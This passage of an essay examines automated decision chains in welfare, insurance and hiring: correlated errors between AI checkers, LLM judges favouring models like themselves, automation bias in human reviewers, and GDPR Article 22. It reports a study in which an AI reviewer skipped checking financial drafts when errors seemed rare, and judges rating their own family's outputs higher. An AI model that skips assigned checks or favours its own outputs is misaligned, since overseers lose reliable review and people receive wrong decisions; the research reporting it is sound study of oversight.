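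Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors seem to overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. With an error rate of e = 0.08 and a correlation of r = 0.56, the formula predicts that two systems would both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases. The second system would then catch roughly 40% of the first system's mistakes, compared with 92% if its errors were independent.

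Using a second system from another company made little difference in these tests. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight model, which anyone can download. A small model is therefore a more independent checker, but it is also wrong on 34% of pairs on average, compared with 11% for the leading models.

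When the two systems have different error rates, the product of the rates replaces e² in the formula, and the square root of e₁(1−e₁)·e₂(1−e₂) replaces e(1−e). On these averages, a leading model checked by a leading model from another company would leave about 5,300 shared errors in 100,000 decisions and send about 11,400 cases to people. With a small model as the checker, there would be about 4,800 shared errors, and about 35,400 cases would go to people. The small model would catch slightly more errors but triple the human workload, and the first system would have been right in about 29,000 of the 35,400 cases.

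Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause of the overlap. Some cases are hard, and when the researchers adjusted for how difficult each pair was for the other leading models, the correlation fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. Whatever the cause, when both systems get a case wrong, the decision subject is left with a wrong decision that no one will look at.

None of these experiments tested systems that decide benefit claims or treatment requests, so their numbers may not apply there. Two systems that read different records could be much less correlated than the ones tested. A low average correlation can also hide a group of cases in which both systems always fail. Ruta's two systems, for example, might have a low correlation across all claims but both refuse everyone whose wages came late. Hossain and colleagues produced a related effect when they changed the answer key so that a group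 of their models shared a weakness. The average correlation between the models' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the models look more independent, but their majority decisions became less reliable.

### Automated judges favour models like themselves

A reviewing system often assesses text that another model wrote, such as a draft refusal or a summary of an appeal. Researchers call a language model that does this a judge, and they have found that judges rate text more favourably when it comes from models similar to them.

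Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. They measured how similar each judge was to each model with a score called CAPA, which is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree by chance, so the score is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them. After the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

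For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key, Llama did better, getting 51% right compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on Helm and explained how it arises. A judge without an answer key in effect compares each answer with the one it would have given. It therefore accepts mistakes it shares and rejects correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. As a result, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. An agency that puts a weaker reviewer over a stronger system should expect some of the reviewer's objections to be wrong.

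A judge model may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so favouritism is hard to separate from quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Models from four open-weight families compared one another's responses to 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No model judged its own responses. Each family's responses received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges.

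Familiarity may explain much of this. Text from their own family was more predictable to the judges, and the measured effect shrank by 61% when the researchers accounted for predictability. A more basic problem is that the judges picked a different winner 55.4% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses.

The effect also appears in newer models and in medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising American physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did, and all eight models showed the bias. Revealing the names reduced the bias by about 0.09 positions, so hiding authorship does not remove it. In 200 simulated consultations, the bias was smaller,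 between 0.5 and 0.6 positions.

These studies mostly measure rankings, marks and preferences, so they don't show how many wrongful refusals a lenient reviewer would approve. A difference of a few points probably matters most in close cases, which are also where a second opinion should be most useful. A controller that uses one model family to both write and review decisions has chosen a reviewer with a known bias in favour of those decisions.

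### How routing and training keep errors in place

In the example with r = 0.5, the 2,625 shared errors get through because the routing rule sends people only the cases where the systems disagree. Many controllers route by confidence instead. A first system that costs less to run decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a more capable system. The second system therefore never reviews the first system's high-confidence mistakes.

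Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this arrangement on 5,003 judgments that people had also made, about material such as student essays and chatbot replies. The first stage was Jev, a fast model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer, and the second was one of three language models that cost at least 16 times as much. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Sending those cases to the second stage would therefore have corrected almost none of them.

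The two-stage arrangement saved a lot of money, but it was never more than 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single system, even when the researchers set the confidence threshold with hindsight. Using more expensive models in the second stage made little difference. However, the human raters had disagreed about most of Jev's confident errors, so some of those errors may be matters of opinion.

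The results were less extreme for a second fast model, Perplexity's Decider. The language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 48%. The Decider also shows how hard it is for a buyer to judge whether two products are independent. Perplexity built it on Alibaba's Qwen model, and its training code uses an OpenAI model to label some examples. One of the three language models in the study also came from OpenAI, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that shared training material of this kind can make errors correlated.

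Training can carry a controller's own errors forward in the same way. Suppose Ruta's agency trains a new checker on last year's 100,000 decisions and treats every decision that stood as correct. People have fixed the cases where the old systems disagreed, but the 2,625 errors the systems shared are still in the files, labeled as correct. If many of those errors involve people whose wages came late, the new checker will learn to refuse such people too.

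The agency's tests probably won't reveal the problem if they use the same files. A checker that reproduced every old mistake would score 100%, while a perfect one would score 97.4%, so the agency would buy the worse system. Successful appeals remove some of the false labels, but mistakes that nobody appealed stay in the files.

AI developers face a similar problem when they use panels of judges to choose training data, often by keeping only the examples on which a large majority agree. Hossain and colleagues simulated this with ten judges and an answer key with a fifth of its labels reversed. About 10% of the examples that passed the filter were wrong when the judges did not share the resulting errors, compared with about 21% when a group of judges shared a weakness. Small models trained on examples with shared errors showed a weaker preference for the better response, although the change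 in their accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

Goel and colleagues found that a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more if the two had made different mistakes to begin with. A new reviewer can therefore learn from an old system, but it learns less the more their mistakes already overlap.

### An outside system with a different aim

If the second system is too similar to the first, one answer is to build it differently. Alfrink and colleagues draw their idea of an outside challenger partly from the legal scholar Niva Elkin-Koren. Online platforms often train their filters to pursue a single goal, such as removing material that infringes copyright, and neglect other public interests, such as fair use and free speech. *Contesting algorithms* (Elkin-Koren, 2020) proposed an adversarial public AI system that would represent those interests and deliberately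 slow removals.

*Speech Contestation by Design* (Elkin-Koren and Perel, 2023) describes a process in which a platform would have to run a post through a public system before removing it. The public system's standards would come from independent bodies such as civil society organisations or the courts. If this system also flagged the post for removal, the post would come down. If not, the platform would have to wait until a human or an automated comparison of the two systems' scores resolved the conflict. Both systems would then learn from the result.

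Their opening example is Manny Marotta, a history graduate who ran an account that reported news from a hundred years earlier. In July 2021, he posted that Adolf Hitler had become leader of the Nazi party, and Instagram automatically removed the post and rejected the appeal. A second filter that also looked for extremist content might well have flagged the same name and photograph, but a system trained to recognise legitimate history might have identified the post as acceptable.

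Marotta's case also shows why this proposal differs from an ordinary accuracy check. Two systems can disagree even when neither has malfunctioned, because they weigh free speech and safety differently. Elkin-Koren and Perel want those disagreements made public so that people can debate them. They would find a long list of disagreements useful, whereas the manager in the earlier example would see it as a burden.

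For this design to work, the public system needs its own training material, because it would repeat the platform's mistakes if it learned from the platform's past removals. It also needs access to posts before they disappear, and Elkin-Koren and Perel suggest that a legal duty or some other incentive could provide it. Someone has to turn the views of courts and civil society groups into enough examples to train a model, and keep those examples up to date. Someone also has to settle conflicts between the two systems, and comparing their scores seems a weak way to do this, since a score of 0.9 for "extremist" and a score of 0.7 for "legitimate history" are not on the same scale.

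Two features of the proposal limit what it can catch. First, it reviews only posts that a platform already wants to remove, so harmful posts that the platform wrongly leaves up never reach the public system. Second, training both systems on the outcome of every dispute will gradually make them more alike. This is partly desirable, because both should stop repeating a mistake once someone has found it. But as disagreements become rarer, the operators will again need to check a sample of agreed cases to find out whether the systems are making fewer errors or sharing more of them.

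### Models that hand cases to people

Another approach, called learning to defer, is to train the first system to recognise when a person would do better. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can pass difficult cases to a human expert. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Madras and colleagues presented the idea in 2018 as a way to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of people and software. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag treated it as a single training problem, in which the model learns both how to decide and when to hand a case over.

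The basic rule assigns each case to the model or the expert, whichever is more likely to be right. Suppose the model is 70% likely to be right about a claim with a missing form, and a caseworker with no more information is 60% likely to be right. The model should keep that case. If the model is 90% likely to be right about a claim with an unusually high monthly income, but a caseworker who can read the payslip is 98% likely to be right, the model should hand the case over. An ordinary confidence threshold of 80% would do the opposite in both cases, because it hands over only those where the model's confidence is below 80%.

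Learning to defer may therefore remedy confident errors, if the model has learned where they occur. To learn this, it needs past cases that experts decided and a reliable record of the right answers. The agency's old files are unsuitable because they record the shared errors as correct. The model also needs probabilities that help distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Jev's confidence was only a modest guide to whether its verdict was correct. On six of the seven sets of material with graded scales, a correct verdict had a higher confidence than a wrong one 57% to 70% of the time, where 50% would be chance. On the seventh, a set of student essays, the figure was 49%.

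Experts' accuracy can also change after the model is trained, as they gain experience, get tired or receive more cases than they can handle. A model that relies on an old estimate of their accuracy may keep sending cases to people who no longer decide them well. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem.

Pugnana and colleagues propose a variation called learning to ask. When expert input would help, a second model trained to use that input makes the prediction. This could suit a case like Ruta's, where a caseworker might only need to supply the month Ruta earned the money. But software would still make the decision, and the caseworker might have no power to change it.

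Both methods depend on people knowing or noticing something that the model's output does not already reflect. Ruta's clerk had a minute per file and no payslip. If the agency trained a deferral model on that clerk's decisions, the data would show the clerk making the same mistakes as the software, so deferring to the clerk would not make the decisions more accurate.

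## How does a human reviewer behave at the end of an automated chain?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2023) reports an experiment on how radiologists respond to wrong answers from software. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI system suggested a category for every image. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

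| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Some of the gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions may exist because those 12 images were harder to read, since the comparison doesn't include readings made without AI.

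A later study made that second comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 experiment led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 in which the tool missed a cancer. In those 14 cases, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these images slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods when using the tool.

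### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer can act on a wrong output, as Dratsch's radiologists did, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, as Chen's readers did. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of both forms from aviation and monitoring work that predates modern AI. The second form is probably more dangerous in a chain. In Ruta's case, the clerk's screen marked nothing as doubtful, so the clerk had no prompt to look for a payslip.

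A reviewer who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone, so such agreement is not always automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, define it as using recommendations from humans more than those from AI, and note that other experiments have found the reverse preference. The danger is that a reviewer rejects a correct output and replaces it with a mistake.

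People may lean one way or the other depending on the kind of decision. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people in an online experiment to make predictions from short profiles, either about someone's income, about whether a defendant would reoffend, or about whether a speed-dater wanted to meet a partner again. The AI advisers were right 70% of the time on all three tasks, while participants were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice. When a single AI was right and a participant's first answer was wrong, participants switched to the correct answer 59% of the time on income but only 36% of the time on reoffending. The advice was equally reliable on both tasks, so its reliability cannot explain the difference. (Nobody received advice from a human, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have listened more to a person.)

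Reviewers still seem to defer to the machine on the difficult cases that a controller is most likely to escalate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. When participants saw the model's two best candidate answers, 77% adopted its suggestion if it was correct, and 61% did so if it was wrong. Even those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the correct answer only 28.9% of the time.

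### Why a good system gets less scrutiny

Most of the decisions that reach a reviewer at the end of a working chain are correct because earlier checks have caught errors, so the reviewer has less to gain from looking closely. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua presents a formal model in which people make less effort as an AI system improves. In this model, a better system can lead to worse decisions overall if the loss of human effort outweighs the gain in the software's accuracy.

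Suppose Ruta's clerk takes 10 minutes to fetch and read a payslip from the archive, and the systems wrongly reject one appeal in 200. The clerk would need about 33 hours, or nearly five working days, to find each mistake. A conscientious person might do this for a week or two, but would probably find it hard to continue for a year.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested similar reasoning on an automated reviewer, an AI model that checked financial drafts for a single wrong figure. The researchers told it how often errors occurred. At an error rate of 5%, a full check took 27 minutes, while skipping it would lose an expected 30 minutes to damage from missed errors. The model checked every line in 54% of these reviews. At 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. It caught every error wherever it checked, so it missed errors only where it chose not to check.

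On these figures, one missed error does 600 minutes of damage, so a full check is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. In the earlier example, two systems were each wrong on 5% of 100,000 cases, with an error correlation of 0.5. If a person had to confirm the decisions of the first system alone, one in 20 would be wrong, so checking would be worthwhile. If the second system is added and the cases where the two disagree go to someone else, only one in 36 of the remaining cases, or 2.8%, is wrong, and checking them is no longer worthwhile. If the person always followed the threshold and caught every error when checking, adding the second system would leave 2,625 mistakes standing that the person would otherwise have caught.

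Real reviewers may not switch so sharply, and the experiment tested software, not people. The calculation also depends on who bears the damage. If the agency counts only the time it takes to correct a file, and not Ruta's unpaid rent, it will stop checking too early.

Habit may matter as well as incentives. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments on different formats of AI assistance. Systems that gave direct answers were associated with more reliance over time than systems that supported a person's own deliberation. When a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article includes no sample sizes or figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. "Appeal has no merit" is a direct answer, and a clerk who handles 400 files a day would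 read many such answers before seeing a wrong one.

Reviewers may not notice that their scrutiny has failed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent, software that carries out a task in several steps. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes had hidden defects. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Many had run checks that were too generic to expose the problem, and some had misread evidence of it.

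Giving reviewers more information about the process doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people check an agent's record of its steps. They designed an interface that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

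### When another system has already agreed

Ruta's clerk saw three outputs that supported the same conclusion. A careful reviewer should give this agreement some weight, but less if the systems share evidence or tend to make the same mistakes. Three recent experiments offer indirect evidence on whether people make that adjustment.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) recruited 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, with the help of an AI system's overall verdict on each. Half also saw two partial verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. All the verdicts came from separate runs of the same model, GPT-5.1.

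The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two partial verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore didn't indicate whether the AI was right. Even so, when the partial verdicts agreed, showing them made participants more likely to accept the overall verdict. Participants followed correct verdicts 80.0% of the time when they saw the agreement and 70.8% when they didn't, but they overrode wrong ones only 25.0% of the time instead of 37.5%. Showing disagreement had almost no effect. Participants overrode wrong verdicts 46.7% of the time when they saw it and 46.2% when they didn't.

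The result on wrong verdicts rests on only eight cars of each kind, so the exact figures may not hold for other cars. But it casts doubt on the usual defence of a second check, which is that a disagreement will alert the human. In this experiment, seeing a disagreement did not make people scrutinise more, and seeing agreement made them scrutinise less.

Tsuchiya and Baba found a similar effect of agreement when they gave some participants three AI advisers at once. In the cases where a participant's first answer was right and most of the AIs were wrong, they measured how often the participant kept the right answer:

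| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two of the three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI made participants much more likely to stand by a correct answer. The researchers did not assign unanimity at random, so the unanimous cases may also have been more misleading in other ways. Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because such panels were usually more accurate. Participants with five advisers also deferred less when one dissented, but when the panel split three to two, the advice no longer improved their accuracy. Some participants with several advisers wrote that the disagreement had confused them.

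The third experiment suggests the opposite. Lu and colleagues asked 516 people to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI recommendation, and most also saw a second opinion, labelled as coming from either another person or another AI model. A second opinion that agreed with the AI recommendation did not make people more likely to follow it, but one that disagreed often made them less likely to, even when the recommendation was correct. The label made little difference.

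The group in this experiment that most resembles an automated chain saw a second AI's opinions, which usually agreed with the first AI's. Its members were not significantly less likely to accept wrong recommendations than people without a second opinion, and they made fewer correct decisions overall, apparently because the second AI led them to doubt recommendations that were correct.

The results may conflict because most people can judge a film review for themselves by reading it, whereas the right price for a used car is much less obvious. People may rely on agreement when they have little other evidence. If so, Ruta's clerk was in a position more like that of the car buyers, since the evidence that could have settled the case was in another archive.

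No published experiment seems to have tested professional reviewers on real cases that one system had decided and a second had endorsed. The participants in these three studies were lay people doing online tasks, who received several pieces of advice before any decision had been made. A clerk who would have to reverse a decision that two systems and a letter have already confirmed may feel more pressure to agree, but this is a guess.

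### Reviewers at work

The experiments so far took place in laboratories or online, where researchers know the right answer to every case. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that research on human oversight is mostly conceptual work and controlled studies like these, often with artificial tasks. Evidence from workplaces shows what reviewers do under real pressure, but usually not which of their decisions were wrong.

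In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to compare the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. The system allowed the company's doctors to reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, which would have taken about 20 hours at the average pace.

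The 1.2 seconds per claim is an average. ProPublica reported that doctors could deny claims in large batches, in which case they would have spent almost no time on most individual claims. Either way, the doctor at the end of the process had medical training and full authority but could not have weighed anything about a particular patient.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said it built the system to pay for certain routine screenings faster by automatically approving correctly coded claims. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) said PxDx covered a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. Both accounts could be partly right, since much of Cigna's defence is about approvals and ProPublica's figures are for denials. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading*, Cigna also denied using the algorithm to reject claims without review.

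According to Becker's in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, state insurance commissioners and federal lawmakers raised concerns after ProPublica's report, and a California lawsuit accused Cigna of denying claims in bulk without individual review. Litigation in California over Cigna's automatic denials was still under way in October 2026.

In 2024, Debby Day, a former medical director at Cigna, described the pressure on its doctors more generally. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, by Rucker and Armstrong, reported her allegations that managers cared more about speed than about correct decisions and that the company threatened to fire her. According to Day, a dashboard recorded how long doctors took over claims, and their speed affected raises and bonuses, so stopping to open a file could reduce a doctor's pay. Cigna said that it did not use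 the scores to track individual doctors.

Laboratory evidence that time pressure increases deference is weaker than the Cigna case might suggest. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 485 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant, half of them with a 30-second limit. The limit generally lowered accuracy, but people relied heavily on the assistant with or without the limit. *Stuck on Suggestions* also found mixed results in earlier research on the effect of time pressure. These results may not apply well to a claims office, because a claims reviewer may need time to find the necessary information, while someone solving a puzzle usually has it all on the screen.

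Even without a deadline, a little extra work can discourage reviewers from correcting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. In Ruta's agency, "Confirm" took one click and "Change" opened a form.

### Poland's one override in a hundred

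Poland's former system for profiling unemployed people shows how personal risk and lack of time together affect human reviewers. According to the civil society publication GISWatch, job centres used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort people into profiles that determined what assistance they could receive. The software combined eight pieces of information from registration, such as age and disability, with 15 from a computer-based interview. The German research institute HIIG reports that the software put 2% of unemployed people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

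The government originally intended the profile as advice that clerks could accept or refuse. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that clerks overrode it in just under one case in 100. The main reason was that they lacked time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

The clerks rarely overrode the software because they were short of time or feared a supervisor. Neither reason has anything to do with whether a profile fits the person, so the 1% override rate is weaker evidence that the software was almost always right. The labour ministry also wanted job centres to make more standardised decisions, and a clerk who often overrode the software would have been working against one of the reasons for introducing it.

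Clerks also took a greater risk by replacing a profile than by accepting it, because a mistake in an accepted profile could be blamed on the system, while a replacement that turned out badly was the clerk's own decision. Sarra predicted this incentive for a final reviewer, and the Polish figures are consistent with his prediction.

### A careful review for some and a click for others

For its report *Recruitment rewired*, announced on 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers about their use of automated recruitment tools. Most thought the software only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions in at least part of the process.

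The chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose tool labelled each candidate red, amber or green and gave the hiring manager access to the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrated on green candidates, reviewed some amber ones and only glanced at red ones before rejecting them. The people the software had marked down therefore received almost no meaningful human review.

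The volume of applications helps explain this behaviour. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 trainee roles. A manager who spent one minute on each would need about 167 hours. The manager can fill the roles from the green list, so reading the red applications looks like a waste of time, even though any wrongly rejected candidates would be among them.

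The ICO's evidence comes from employers who volunteered to take part, not from an audit, and these employers may have been more careful than the rest. The evidence can show how managers worked, but it does not cover outcomes for candidates, such as how many good applicants the managers missed. The ICO cites a separate survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff, by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

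### More overriding is not always better

The rate at which people overrule the software doesn't alone show whether a review process works, because reviewers also overrule it when it is right. Mishra's participants rejected the AI's verdict in 30.5% of their judgments, and the AI had been correct in about two thirds of those. When there are only two possible answers, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right, so these overrides lowered it.

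Participants would have been right more often if they had always agreed with the AI. The AI was right on 75% of the cars, while participants who saw only its overall verdict were right on 61.8%. The most informative display, with partial verdicts and explanations, raised this to 66.9%, mainly because people followed the AI more often. Mishra and colleagues also cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that combinations of humans and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

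However, the participants were amateurs, and the study excluded professional car dealers. A caseworker who can read a payslip that the software never used should be right much more often when overriding the software. Without the payslip, the caseworker may be guessing, and telling them to override more often would then only add errors.

Reviewers can also be good at rejecting a tool's false alarms but poor at noticing what it misses. In Chen's mammography study, readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy images on which the tool raised a false alarm, up from 21% when they worked alone. On one of these images, the tool showed three marks with suspicion scores of 35% or less. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked the image when working alone, but only two did so with the tool, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. The same readers missed far more cancers when the tool failed to mark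 them, so a single rate of disagreement with the tool would hide both effects.

Human review doesn't reliably remove a system's bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made decisions using a risk score. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. The participants anchored on the score and incorporated the model's pattern into their own judgment.

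Even overrides that correct real mistakes can introduce unfairness. Suppose the agency's systems wrongly reject 100 appeals, half from people who write fluent letters and half from people who don't. A reviewer who finds fluent letters more convincing reverses 40 of the first group's rejections and 10 of the second's. Every override is correct and the number of errors is halved, but 40 of the 50 people still wrongly refused are people who don't write fluent letters.

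## When does the law treat a decision as made without a human?

The letter truthfully told Ruta that an officer had reviewed her case, and that review may also have helped the agency legally. European law restricts serious decisions that software makes alone, so a controller that can show a person took part may escape the restriction. Whether the clerk's involvement is enough depends on how much a human has to contribute and which step in the process counts as the decision.

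### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusal of a benefit claim has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention as examples of decisions with similarly significant effects.

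Article 22 is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the EU reads it as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it. Under the exceptions in Article 22(2), a controller may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision afterwards.

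In Ruta's case, software issued the original refusal before any person had seen the claim, so that refusal was solely automated, even if the clerk later reviewed it carefully. The agency has no contract with her, and consent from someone who needs help with the rent would be hard to call free. The agency would therefore need a statute that allows automated refusals and protects claimants. The clerk's work affects only whether the later decision to reject her appeal was solely automated.

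### A token human does not count

A controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", according to WP251, the guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. If an employee routinely applies software-generated profiles and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. To count, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If the software only makes a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account, the decision falls outside Article 22.

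Ruta's clerk had the authority but never saw the payslip, so the rejection of her appeal was probably solely automated too. Cigna's doctors denied claims without opening the patient's file. They worked under American law, but they would have had the same problem under these guidelines.

Taken literally, "all the relevant data" is a very hard standard to meet. A caseworker who reads the payslip but misses an old letter in the file has not considered everything, yet few people would say that software made the decision. The guidelines set no minimum review time or override rate, and they don't bind the courts. Under the guidelines, controllers should record how much humans are involved, and at what stage, as part of the risk assessment that the GDPR requires for such systems. For Ruta's agency, an accurate record would show that no person is involved before the appeal.

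The rule gives controllers a bad incentive to employ nominal reviewers. A controller that admits to deciding by software has to fit an exception and usually has to offer human intervention afterwards, but a controller with a nominal reviewer avoids both requirements unless somebody shows that the review is a sham. Wagner gave this as one of the reasons for quasi-automation. As a result, a person whose case gets a token review can end up with fewer rights than a person whose case gets no human review.

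### Which step is the decision?

The guidelines are mostly written for cases with one system and one person. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, in *Is that your final decision?* (2021), examined how Article 22 applies to processes with several stages, some automated and some human. They raised five complications, all of which appear in the chains described so far.

A process can have enough human input overall but almost none for some of the people it assesses. In the ICO's recruitment report, one employer's manager read the answers of candidates marked green but only glanced at those of candidates marked red. The manager took a real part in the process overall, but software had more or less decided the outcome for anyone marked red. A court might find the process lawful if it examined it as a whole, but not if it examined the case of one rejected candidate.

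It can also be unclear which event was the decision. In Ruta's chain it might be the score passing 80%, the checker's release of the refusal, the letter, or the clerk's click. Only the click involved a human, so the agency would want to call it the decision and treat everything before it as preparation.

Another question is whether significance depends on what the software could have done to a person or on what actually happened. An American insurer's software, for example, approves some treatment requests at once and sends the rest to clinicians. If possible outcomes count, Article 22 might cover every patient the software sorts. If only actual outcomes count, the patients it approved have little to complain about, and any patient who was refused was refused by a clinician. On that reading, the sorting falls outside Article 22, even though it exposed patients to the risk of refusal.

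An early automated stage can also rule out an outcome before any human sees the case. Suppose a company receives 10,000 applications and its software passes 500 to a manager. Even if the manager reads each of those carefully, no human has reviewed the other 9,500.

Finally, Binns and Veale warned that focusing on the last step may distract from important earlier ones. The software that read Ruta's payslip settled her appeal, even though it was only filling in a form and hardly anyone would call that a decision.

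Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find an interpretation that was clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases. Two years later, the Court of Justice had to choose an interpretation for credit scores.

### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit reference agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the result to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. It told her the score and outlined how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

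SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. If that were right, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, because it had made no automated decision, and the lender could not have given her one, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected this argument (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court read the word "decision" broadly, partly to close the gap in legal protection that OQ had faced. Producing the score still counts as an automated decision when an employee at the lender is involved, provided the employee relies heavily enough on the score.

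The judgment sets no threshold for how much weight the score must carry. The Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A high refusal rate, like a low override rate, is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that a lender's staff are copying the score, because they may be reading each applicant's bank statements and reaching the same answer.

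It is also unclear how far the ruling reaches. Suppose Ruta's agency had bought its 92% estimate from an outside company. She would face the same gap as OQ, so the Court's reasoning seems to cover her. But the Court's formula refers to contracts, and a state benefit isn't a contract.

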